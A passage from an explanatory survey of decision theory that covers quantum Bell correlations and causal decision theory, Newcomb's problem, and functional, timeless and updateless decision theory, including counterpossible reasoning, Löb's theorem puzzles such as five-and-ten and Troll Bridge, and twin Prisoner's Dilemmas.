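The published reply is *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* (Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper 2017). William Harper had developed an early version of CDT with Gibbard. The paper's main objection is that the conditions contradict the hypotheses they are meant to apply to. The second hypothesis is that the readings depend on each other, but one of the conditions makes them independent. The third is that each reading depends on the distant setting, which another condition rules out. Together with free choice of settings,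 the conditions imply a Bell inequality, so anyone who accepted them, including a follower of EDT, would bet against the experimental evidence.

Koberinski and colleagues think Ahmed and Caulton take the word "causal" in CDT too seriously. In their view, CDT requires you to match your credence in "if I did A, S would happen" to the chance of S given A. Causes are usually a good guide to these chances, but entanglement shows that events can also depend on each other by law without one causing the other. Quantum theory gives the relevant chances, so causal theorists should use them regardless of how they explain the correlations. Under CDT, the bet on a match is then worth 50 cents and the bet on a difference 75 cents, the same as under EDT.

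Why, then, should a causal theorist not also count the correlation between your choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem? Koberinski and colleagues give a small version in which the predictor is a personality test you took two days ago. A common cause explains this correlation, which disappears once you take that cause into account. The quantum correlations remain even after you account for common causes, at least if the settings are free. In the quantum bets, your choice between "match" and "differ" is also not evidence about the readings once you know the settings.

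Ahmed and Caulton had anticipated part of this reply. They say that CDT needs the chances for a single run of the experiment, which can vary between runs and need not equal the long-run frequencies. Similarly, in any one game of Newcomb's problem the box is already full or empty, although its contents match people's choices over many games. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows the chances to vary between runs. If the chances on every run satisfy a Bell inequality, so does their average, and with free settings the long-run frequencies should be close to that average. The single-run chances Ahmed and Caulton want could therefore fit the results only if they were correlated with the settings. That would make the second and third hypotheses much like the first.

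Schwarz doubts that any kind of chance measures only causal influence. Suppose the experiment is over, both devices were at setting 3, and someone offers you a bet on a match before telling you the readings. Buying the bet cannot affect the readings. If we concluded that the chance of a match was one half whether or not you bought the bet, the overall chance would be one half. But the readings must already match. Schwarz thinks CDT should instead use the quantum chances that would hold if you chose particular settings, which gives the sensible advice.

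Koberinski and colleagues' reply to the first hypothesis, that the hidden state is correlated with the settings, is less convincing. They object that the hypothesis assigns every measurement an answer in advance, regardless of what else the experimenter measures, and cite a theorem by Bell, Kochen and Specker that no such theory can reproduce quantum theory. But the table shows that instructions for three settings are possible. These instructions conflict with the 25% figure only if the settings are independent of them, and under this hypothesis the two are correlated.

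Someone who believes in superdeterminism faces a real analogue of Newcomb's problem. If they would take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, they should apparently bet on a match because the instructions are already fixed. Ahmed and Caulton accept the parallel and would take one box, for essentially the same statistical reason that they would bet on a difference. A causal theorist who agrees with Dorr might still avoid the bad bet on a match. If the microscopic past would have been slightly different had they chosen other settings, the particles' instructions might have been different too.

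Ahmed and Caulton argue that any credence at all in one of their three hypotheses is a strong reason to reject CDT. For most people, though, the loss would be small. Suppose your credence in superdeterminism is 0.12, the rest is in non-local causation, and you think that any instructions would produce a match a third of the time. For CDT, the probability of a match is then:

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 0.333 = 0.26

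With Ahmed's prizes, CDT still recommends betting on a difference, which it values at 74 cents, over betting on a match, which it values at 52 cents. If a match paid $2.90, CDT would value betting on a match at 75.4 cents and recommend it. That bet would actually return 72.5 cents on average, compared with 75 cents for betting on a difference, so following CDT would lose you an average of 2.5 cents per bet. With a smaller credence in superdeterminism, the possible loss would be smaller.

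### Free choice and prediction

Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, argues that physicists and two-boxers usually rely on the same strong idea of freedom, called independent free choice. A choice is free in this sense if it is uncorrelated with everything outside its future light cone (the region that a signal from the choice could reach without exceeding the speed of light) and if everything outside that cone would have been the same had the agent chosen differently. The whole past lies outside the cone, including the particles' hidden state and the predictor's forecast.

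Contingent free choice is weaker. It requires only that, for each option, there is a possible world in which the agent takes it. That world may also differ in other ways, including in its past. You can therefore choose one box freely even though someone predicted it, and it can also be true that the prediction would have been different if you had taken both. Fourny does not think the choice causes the prediction. But the claim that the prediction would have been different is a backtracking counterfactual, which most causal theorists exclude.

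Fourny illustrates the difference with a baker, Peter, who can give Mary a loaf and trust her to pay afterwards. If he keeps the loaf, both get 0. If she takes it and pays, both get 1. If she takes it without paying, he loses 1 and she gains 2. On the usual analysis, Mary would not pay once she had the loaf, so Peter keeps it. But suppose each can predict the other perfectly, and would have done so whatever they had chosen. If Mary were not going to pay, Peter would have foreseen it and kept the loaf, so the outcome where she takes it without paying cannot happen. She can get the loaf only by paying, so they trade.

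Fourny proposes treating a quantum experiment as a similar game, in which the physicist chooses a measurement and the universe chooses a result. The result could be predictable in principle, but only measurements that someone actually makes would have results. Bell's theorem does not rule out such a theory, because the theory allows the settings to be correlated with the particles' earlier state. But it would still need to explain why the readings match exactly 25% of the time.

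Contingent free choice does not settle Newcomb's problem either. It allows the prediction to have changed with your choice but, as Fourny acknowledges, does not require it. A two-boxer can agree that you could have chosen differently and still maintain that the contents of the box would have been the same.

Experiments have confirmed the quantum statistics very precisely. Koberinski and colleagues cite a 2015 test with entangled photons that closed the main loopholes in earlier work. Such results rule out any theory that satisfies all three of Bell's assumptions, but do not show which assumption is false. The Big Bell Test, published in 2018, used choices made by many people to set the measurements. A superdeterminist could reply that these choices also had a common cause with the particles' hidden states, however unlikely that seems.

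If Cavalcanti is right about CDT, its followers would accept different bets depending on which causal account they believed, even though they all expected the same experimental results. Their bets would therefore reveal their views about what underlies quantum theory.

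## Treating a choice as the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on a mathematical link between a choice and another event, rather than a physical link such as backward causation, a common cause or entanglement. You choose by following a procedure that turns your beliefs and goals into an act, and this procedure has one correct output for each input. An accurate predictor has run the same procedure or reasoned correctly about it, so the prediction matches your choice for the same reason that two working calculators agree on a sum.

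In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) works out this comparison in detail, using two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both and know they work, but you have not done the multiplication. Someone you trust says the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might then pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186. But you would not pay even ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186 and the Neptune one shows 669,168.

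An ordinary causal graph gets this wrong because it would trace the agreement to a common cause, such as the factory that made both calculators. Once you knew the complete physical state of both, their results would be independent in the graph, so your credence that they would disagree in this way would be one quarter and the second ticket would be worth $25. But you would still not know the product, because the calculators' starting states don't tell you the answer unless you also do the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. He uses the node to represent ignorance, and does not claim that numbers physically affect the world.

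Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings at 7 a.m., run the copy, and fill the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. The original chooses at 8 a.m. In Yudkowsky's graph, a node for the output of Andy's decision procedure has arrows to both the copy's choice and the original's. Andy only needs to see that he and the copy are running the same computation, whereas in Aaronson and Neal's causal argument he would need to wonder whether he is the copy.

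### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Under timeless decision theory, you ask how good the world would be if the computation you are now running returned each possible output, and you return the one with the best result. If Andy's computation returns "one box", so does the copy's, and the box holds the million. Andy still takes one box if the predictor runs a different program instead of an exact copy, as long as he expects it to give the same answer.

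Timeless decision theory ignores some correlations between choices and outcomes. In Yudkowsky's variant of the smoking lesion, a gene makes people chew gum and also causes fatal throat abscesses, although gum protects against them. Choosing to chew is evidence that you have the gene, but the output of your decision procedure has no effect on your genes, so the theory recommends chewing.

Yudkowsky was slow to publish, and Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum Less Wrong, combined ideas from the forum's discussions into an alternative. Dai imagines an AI that can read its own program, S. It receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. If it returns Y, then every program that runs S on X receives Y. The choice also has consequences for any program that uses a different but logically equivalent procedure.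 Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it. The AI chooses the output Y with the highest value of:

sum over all E of P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is one way the programs the AI cares about might run, U(E) is how much the AI values E, and P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y. In Dai's proposal, an unspecified "mathematical intuition" subroutine calculates P_Y.

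This became updateless decision theory (UDT), so called because the AI does not begin by discarding the possibilities that its observations rule out. In one of Dai's examples, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the AI for $100. On tails, it gives the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent that updated on this would see nothing to gain by paying. Dai's AI still considers both ways the coin could have landed. If the predictor is accurate, a policy of paying on heads earns $4,950 on average (0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100), so the AI pays.

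An agent that chooses each output separately can fail to coordinate with copies that receive different inputs. Suppose two copies, one told "1" and the other "2", win a prize only if they press different buttons. Neither copy can work out which button to press without knowing what the other does. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version in which the agent compares complete tables of inputs and outputs, picks the best table, and then looks up its input. One winning table assigns the left button to input "1" and the right button to input "2".

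### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present the general idea as a rival to CDT and EDT. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. They state CDT and FDT as follows:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

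E is expected value, V is what the agent gets, x is what it has observed, and P is its credences. G is a graph of what depends on what, and in FDT it includes mathematical dependence as well as causation. Under CDT, the agent intervenes on its physical act, while under FDT it intervenes on the output of the decision function that produces the act. A CDT agent updates on x, but in FDT x helps to specify which output to intervene on. This difference matters when the boxes are transparent.

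The formula refers to itself, because the agent's model must contain a node for the output of the function that uses the model. This self-reference is harmless, since a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, and the agent does not need to know the node's value in advance.

In Newcomb's problem, the graph has two paths from the function to the winnings:

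function's output → act → winnings

function's output → prediction → opaque box → winnings

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting the function's output to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 0.01. So:

U(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

U(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion does not run or model anyone's decision function, so the graph has no arrow from the function's output to cancer, and FDT recommends smoking. Neal's category predictor looks more like the lesion than like Andy's copy, since it works from facts such as height and education. FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes with this predictor, unless many of the people in its records reason as you do.

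An agent who follows FDT can work out that she will take one box, and so can be 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that she should then take the other box too. They answer that to imagine taking both, she has to imagine her function returning "both boxes", and in that case the box is probably empty. They compare holding the prediction fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336. A two-boxer will not find this answer decisive, because it assumes that the function's output is the right thing to vary.

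### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Under determinism, supposing a different choice already meant supposing a different past or an exception to the laws of physics. FDT requires the stranger supposition that a given function returns a different output for the same input, which no change to the past or the laws could bring about. If your decision function returns "one box", then "it returns both boxes" is false in the same way as "6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159". Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible supposition a counterpossible, and an agent using FDT has to evaluate at least one counterpossible to compare two options.

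Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that would revise an agent's credences to fit any mathematical statement, true or false, but they did not know how to define one. Their formula avoids the problem by assuming that the agent already has the graph G. They say how to construct such graphs may be the largest open problem for FDT.

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that mathematicians do make impossible suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction. In such proofs they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. But every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then "FDT recommends taking both" is such a falsehood. On this reading, if FDT did recommend both, the opaque box would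 be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

It is unclear how to limit what follows from a false mathematical supposition. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* considers the supposition that 6,288 + 1,048 does not equal 7,336. If the other rules of arithmetic stay the same, you can subtract 1,048 from both sides and conclude that 6,288 does not equal itself. Alternatively, addition might work differently for just these two numbers. The supposition doesn't specify which of these to imagine.

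Schwarz adds that the revised credences would not obey the laws of probability. The agent would presumably be certain that the supposition is true while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximisation from simpler principles, also covers FDT, but Schwarz notes that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. He also asks whether supposing that FDT gives a different answer in this problem leaves its answers in other problems unchanged. If it doesn't, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

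Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical" and point out that people already reason well about mathematical claims that may be false. Yudkowsky's earlier paper explains how this could work. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. An agent who has not finished deciding is in a similar position, because any option might still be the output of its computation. Yudkowsky thinks CDT does worse, because a causal theorist imagines Andy and his copy giving different answers, which anyone can already see is impossible if they run the same computation.

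Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. When he considers taking one box, he imagines that his decision function returns "one box". In Andy's case this would leave the copy's earlier choice unexplained. But computers can malfunction, so a causal theorist can instead suppose a small fault in Andy's hardware at 8 a.m., much as Lewis supposes a small miracle. Such a fault is unlikely but mathematically possible.

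The appeal to ignorance also stops working once the agent learns what its computation returns. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) concluded that making good decisions requires a better theory of counterfactual reasoning than anyone had. They also tried to build one.

### Graphs with logical nodes

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, the expected value under CDT is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so a CDT agent defects. A logical graph instead has one node for the shared program, with an arrow to each player's act. Setting this node to "cooperate" gives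 each program 2 and setting it to "defect" gives each 1, so the programs cooperate.

To draw this graph, the agent has to recognise that the other player runs the same program, even if it is written in another language or disguised. The graph is harder to draw when the other player is not an exact copy. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice 20% of the time. The graph then needs a second node for whatever determines whether the choices match. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. These payoffs are easy to calculate once the agent has the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein have no general method for finding such a graph in a description of the world.

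They also lack a rule for how a change spreads from one logical node to another. If your program returned a different output, the output of a program that copies yours would obviously change too. It is less obvious what would happen to a program that never mentions yours but tends to agree with it, or to someone who relies on a rough model of you.

### Searching for proofs

Their other attempt does not need a graph. The agent's program is A() and the world is a program E() that contains it. The agent searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe what programs do. It proceeds as follows:

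1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome o in turn, go through the actions and check whether PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = o".
3. Take the first action a for which it does.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the agent starts with the outcome worth 3 and finds no proof that either action leads to it. It then tries the outcome worth 2. PA proves that if A() returns "cooperate", the other player cooperates too and the agent gets 2, so the agent cooperates. Finding this proof also locates the agent in the world, so the agent doesn't need a separate step to do that.

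No real computer could run this agent, since it has to know whether a proof exists anywhere in an infinite list. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice, but the definition has a serious flaw. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose you use the method to find the best action for a program that always returns "Low", when "High" would earn 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA can prove that the program does not return "Med". It can therefore prove that if the program returns "Med", it earns 3. If the search reaches "Med" before "High", it will pick "Med" as the best action.

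### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can make the same mistake about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent A() can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and U() is the amount it gets, so U() = 5 if A() = 5, and U() = 10 if A() = 10. Suppose the agent looks for a proof that taking $5 pays more, takes $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes $10. This agent takes $5, even though its procedure looks safe.

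Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The second half looks absurd. It is nevertheless true if the agent takes $5, because A() = 10 is then false. Now consider this argument:

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. The agent finds the proof, according to which $5 is better than nothing, so it takes $5.
3. U() is then 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of S is true as well.

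This argument can be formalized in PA, because PA can describe the agent's program. PA therefore proves "if PA proves S, then S is true". Löb's theorem states that whenever PA proves a sentence of this form, it also proves S. So PA proves S, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Everything PA has proved is true, but the agent mistakenly reads "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as information about what would happen if it took the $10.

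Soares and Fallenstein's search order avoids this when an agent examines its own program. Suppose PA could prove that the agent does not take some action a. PA would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent would take either a or another action that PA proves leads to that outcome. Taking a would make PA's proof false, so the agent takes the other action and gets the best outcome. So if the best outcome is out of reach, PA cannot prove of any action that the agent won't take it, and no misleading proofs of this kind exist. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a way to get $10 and finds one. But the argument works only for an agent examining itself, so it does not help with the program that always returns "Low".

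The standard fix for other designs is a rule that researchers call playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If PA does, the agent immediately takes that action. If PA proved S, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10 note, because PA proves that taking the note pays $10. The agent would find this proof and take the $10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if PA proves only truths, it does not prove S. The argument from Löb's theorem fails at the second step, because a proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes $5.

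An agent with limited time has to search a little further for proofs about its own actions than for proofs about payoffs, or it might find a proof of S without noticing what S implies. More seriously, the patch blocks only proofs that the agent won't take an action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses another problem, Troll Bridge, which can arise even with the patch. The agent wants to get across a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA is presumably consistent, so crossing should be safe.

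Suppose PA proves that the bridge will blow up if the agent crosses. The agent would then cross only because of the chicken rule, which requires a proof that it won't cross. If the rule made it cross, PA could also prove that it crosses, so PA would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent does not cross. The paper calls this "a very odd stance", since the agent refuses to cross because crossing would show that its own logic is unsound. It proposes that the agent commit to crossing even if it finds such a proof. The argument then fails, the proof does not exist, and the agent never has to act on the commitment.

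*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* instead allows an action the agent does not take to imply several incompatible outcomes, but arranges the choice so that these implications never lead to a worse result.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 has no well-defined credence about what would happen if it did. Giving every action some chance of happening by accident would supply one, but that credence can be misleading. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a case in an argument against EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100, and believes that it takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disrupts its brain, in which case it would need a $1,000 medical check-up. Under EDT it values the $100 at −$900 and takes the $1, so it never learns that it could have taken the $100 on purpose without needing the check-up.

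### When the agent can simulate its predictor

In the problem called agent simulates predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, which is the reverse of the usual case. Suppose the predictor can check only fairly short proofs, and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent knows the predictor's program and has time to finish running it.

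An agent that can run the predictor learns whether the opaque box is full. If it is full, the agent can prove that taking only that box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent can prove that taking only that box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor cannot prove that the agent will take only one, unless the predictor's axioms are unsound. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not run the predictor, but could prove that the prediction would match its choice, might have received the million.

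The extra computing power hurts the agent because it lets the agent prove what the prediction is. The agent then holds the prediction fixed, as a causal theorist holds fixed the contents of the box. Neal excluded this situation from Newcomb's problem by requiring that the chooser know nothing that would reveal the prediction. But an agent that reasons by proof may work out the prediction itself if it thinks for too long.

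A natural remedy is to make the agent updateless about mathematics as well as observations. It would choose a policy before running the predictor and follow that policy whatever the result, so it would take one box. But the agent has to do some mathematics before choosing in order to understand the problem, and there is no obvious point at which it should stop.

### A logical do-operator

*Operationalizing FDT*, an online post, tries to define what it means to intervene on a logical node. Its main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if she predicts that you will pay her once you get there. In the post, the rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. You get 999 if your algorithm outputs the choice to pay, and 0 otherwise.

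The difficulty comes when you are already in town. In an ordinary causal graph, the effects of your act lie in the future, so you cannot have observed them yet. In a logical graph, "I am in town" is an effect of "my algorithm pays", and you can observe it before you decide. An intervention therefore needs a rule for what to do with such observations. The post compares four:

| | Keep what you know about later nodes | Forget what you know about later nodes |
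|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Like an ordinary intervention: don't pay | The post's main definition: pay |
| Keep the incoming arrows | Ordinary EDT: don't pay | EDT with forgetting: pay |

On the main definition, you forget the values of all the nodes that your output influences, cut the arrows leading into the output, and then condition on it. Another rule also involves forgetting these values but leaves the arrows in place. The two rules differ when a correlation does not come from your choice. Suppose you find a proof that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both, and burning the money does not affect whether you die. You keep the $10 if you cut the arrows and burn it if you leave them in place. The post's author is not sure which rule is better.

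An agent that has simulated its predictor should also benefit from forgetting the result. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the predictor's, the agent ignores what the simulation showed and takes one box.

All of this depends on having the graph. The post suggests finding it from patterns of conditional independence, as statisticians do with ordinary causes. But you cannot see a correlation between two facts if you are already certain of both. The agent might therefore go back to an earlier state in which it did not know them. Another suggestion works even for known facts, and measures how much the shortest proofs of A and B have in common:

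shared structure = length of proof of A + length of proof of B − length of proof of both

If proving two facts, A and B, together takes much less work than proving each separately, they are related. A commenter objected that this test could detect only positive dependence, since having a proof of A never makes B harder to prove. The measure is also symmetrical, so by itself it cannot show which fact influences the other. Conditional independence does not always settle the direction either. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the common-cause and backward graphs fit the same records. The author hopes that real graphs contain enough other variables to rule out the wrong directions. For now, the method is to guess the graph and then revise it until the independences look right.

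The author is sceptical of CDT, which counts only physical causes, partly because it recommends defecting against a twin and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. CDT can also make an agent worry about impossible events. Suppose someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. If at least two of the copies press a button, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one does, it loses $1. All three must do the same thing, so the agent cannot lose the dollar. But a CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press will imagine being the only one who does, and so won't press. The author admits that FDT also involves impossible suppositions, but finds them more reasonable than this one.

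### Whether the supposition has to be impossible

Schwarz asks why FDT needs you to suppose a mathematical falsehood when you could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses one box in this problem". This claim is contingent, because agents of that kind could exist, whether or not they followed FDT, even if you are not one of them. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume, without explaining why, that the agent is certain of following FDT and holds this fixed in every supposition.

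Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea in their paper. An agent could ask "what if I used a different decision function?" for each function on a list of alternatives, then imitate the best one. They argue that this does not help, because the predictor has predicted the output of the agent's actual function, d, and imagining the use of another function leaves that prediction unchanged. For the prediction to change too, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved differently, which is another counterpossible.

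The reply works against some predictors but not others. If the predictor forecasts your choice by examining you, Schwarz's supposition seems enough. If you had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have examined that agent and made a different forecast, which is mathematically possible. Likewise, Andy's copy would have been different if Andy had been different at 7 a.m.

Supposing that you were a different kind of agent is not enough when the other party never examined you. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species on opposite sides of the universe might independently arrive at the same decision theory. If you met a member of the other species in a Prisoner's Dilemma, that supposition would leave their choice unchanged, so you would defect. Under FDT you would cooperate, because you would both be computing the same function. Schwarz would not mind losing this result, since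 he thinks you should defect even against your own clone. Someone who wants to keep it needs the impossible supposition, or at least some way of supposing that the shared function returns something else.

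## Whether the link between matching decisions is mathematical or physical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two choices are certain to match. You are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it light-years away and gives both of you exactly the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard, some markers and a choice. You can cooperate, which sends $1,000,000 to the other program, or defect, which gets you $1,000. Your payoffs are:

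| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. CDT recommends defecting, because no signal from you could reach the copy before it chooses, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. If your credence that the copy will cooperate is 0.01, CDT values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. EDT values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000, because you can be sure the copy will do what you do. FDT assigns the same values as EDT, but on the grounds that both programs compute the same function.

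Carlsmith thinks defecting here is "totally crazy". Nobody should expect $10,000 from cooperating, because a program that cooperates in this situation always gets a million. CDT still advises defecting if you are unsure which program you are, as you might be unsure whether you are a predictor's simulation. Whichever one you are, you care only about your own money, and defecting gets you $1,000 more.

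If you want certain words to appear on the copy's whiteboard, you only have to write them on yours. If someone offered you $10 million to make the two boards differ, you would fail. Flipping a coin, as some of Carlsmith's readers suggested, would not help, because the copy would flip one too, and in two identical deterministic simulations both coins would land the same way. Real randomness from outside the simulations could break the link, but only by giving the two programs different inputs.

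Carlsmith also argues that you should ignore the outcome in which you cooperate and the copy defects, because it cannot happen. But if the program in fact defects on these inputs, mutual cooperation cannot happen either. As with Andy and his copy, the argument depends on what you can rule out before you decide.

### Shared history or shared function

On the physical account, the two programs match because they came from one original and run under the same laws. Suppose you were copied on Monday and choose on Friday. As in the common-cause graph, your state on Monday and the rules for running you together determine what both programs do on Friday. Carlsmith adds that if you can choose freely in a deterministic world, you can in a sense choose what Monday's state leads to. On Saturday, you could run an untouched backup from Monday on Friday's inputs and see it make the same choice you did.

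On the mathematical account, two systems that compute the same function on the same input match because the function has only one output for that input. This holds whatever their history, and copying is only one way they could have come to compute the same function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presented FDT in a leading philosophy journal, treats every implementation of a function as giving the same result, even in counterfactuals.

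Gary Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* gives an example of each kind of link. The physical example resembles Suzie's bet on the past. By raising a hand, Drescher can make it true that the state of the universe a billion years ago led to the raised hand. He denies that this causes or changes anything in the past, but thinks he has as much choice about this fact as about whether he raises his hand. In the mathematical example, which resembles Yudkowsky's calculators, two people add the same numbers correctly.

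The physical and mathematical accounts differ over what you change when you suppose that you chose differently. Imagine that Monday's backup is a file you have read in full but never run. On the physical account, a different choice needs a different physical cause. If that difference was already in Monday's file, the copy would have chosen differently too. If it was a late fault in your own hardware, like the one a causal theorist can suppose in Andy's case, the copy's choice would have stayed the same. On the mathematical account, you leave the file and the hardware alone and suppose that the same program returns something else. This changes the thing you don't know, which is what the file will output. But the supposition is a counterpossible, meaning that it supposes something impossible, and Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT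 still has no satisfactory theory of counterpossibles.

### Whether you control the copy

Carlsmith finds it eerie that you can write on a whiteboard light-years away. Nate Soares, one of the originators of FDT, replied that this seems like magic only if "you" refers to just one of the two programs. Soares thinks there is no further fact about which of them is you until they receive different information. He compares them to a person about to look at a quantum coin, in a universe where each result occurs in its own branch. Before looking, this person is not yet the one who will see heads or the one who will see tails. In the same way, "you" refers to both programs, so you act in both places.

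If this is right, even a causal argument might support cooperating, because a single choice has effects in both rooms. A causal theorist can answer that movements in two rooms are two events, however we describe the agent making them, and that each program is paid separately.

Soares also distinguishes a whole person from the smaller procedure that makes a particular decision. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if they both go after a stag, but a hunter who does so alone gets nothing and would have done better to catch a hare. Soares expects that if he and Carlsmith played this game, both would recognise it, do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. The calculation would control both choices without either player controlling the other. They would probably fail, however, to win a bonus for separately drawing the same funny picture for a child, because their drawings would depend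 on many things they do not share. Likewise, a predictor might easily foresee how many boxes you will take but not what you would draw.

Carlsmith identifies with the whole person. If his decision procedure were also running in a squid-like creature ten light-years away, controlling that creature would still feel to him like controlling something other than himself. Both accept that this part of the disagreement may be about how to use the word "you".

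However, Soares thinks a decision procedure can influence only what comes after it runs somewhere. If it ran in a predictor's simulation yesterday, it can influence what is in the box today. Presumably nothing was running Drescher's decision procedure a billion years ago, so on this view Drescher seems to have no control over the ancient state of the universe.

In online discussions of Drescher's example, some decision theorists speak of "logical control". They argue that you could know the ancient state completely without knowing where it leads, so raising your hand settles the output of a mathematical function that includes you. They add that if physics is mathematical, every ordinary choice works this way. Others think "control" suggests causation and prefer to say only that you have a choice about the output. Sceptics point out that two atoms with the same starting position and velocity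 would also move alike in separate rooms, and nobody thinks one controls the other.

*Timeless Control*, a 2008 essay, answers a related worry, that the state of the world at 6:30 already settles what happens at 7:30 and so leaves you nothing to control at 7:00. It replies that the whole determined structure includes your decision at 7:00. This is a good reply to fatalism, because your decision is one of the causes of the later event. Your decision does not cause the copy's act, however. If someone seized your arm and made you press the other button, your payment to the copy would change, but the copy would still press the same button. So logical control differs from ordinary causal control, even if both matter to a rational choice.

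### A predictor that reads a marker

The two accounts differ when a predictor computes nothing like your reasoning. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at your nationality. Something in people's upbringing might then link nationality to choice, making the link physical, through a common cause. But the predictor has not computed your decision function, so FDT appears to recommend taking both boxes, as it does with most versions of Neal's category predictor.

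MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to accept FDT. He doubts that one-boxing ever appealed to people because they thought the predictor had run a simulation.

Several people who replied to MacAskill were happy to take both boxes if the predictor looks only at nationality, because it would make the same forecast about a Scot whatever that Scot chose. Taking both boxes is also right under EDT if you can work out the forecast from your nationality.

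Abram Demski, another decision theorist, thought there might still be some logical link. Suppose you are among the one in ten Scots who take both boxes because of a fairy tale they grew up with. If your reasoning had led you to take one box, theirs might have done the same. When the predictor goes by what the majority of Scots do, whether this matters depends on how evenly they are split. Another 10% taking one box would change the forecast if 45% already do, but not if only 20% do.

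### Matching programs with separate origins

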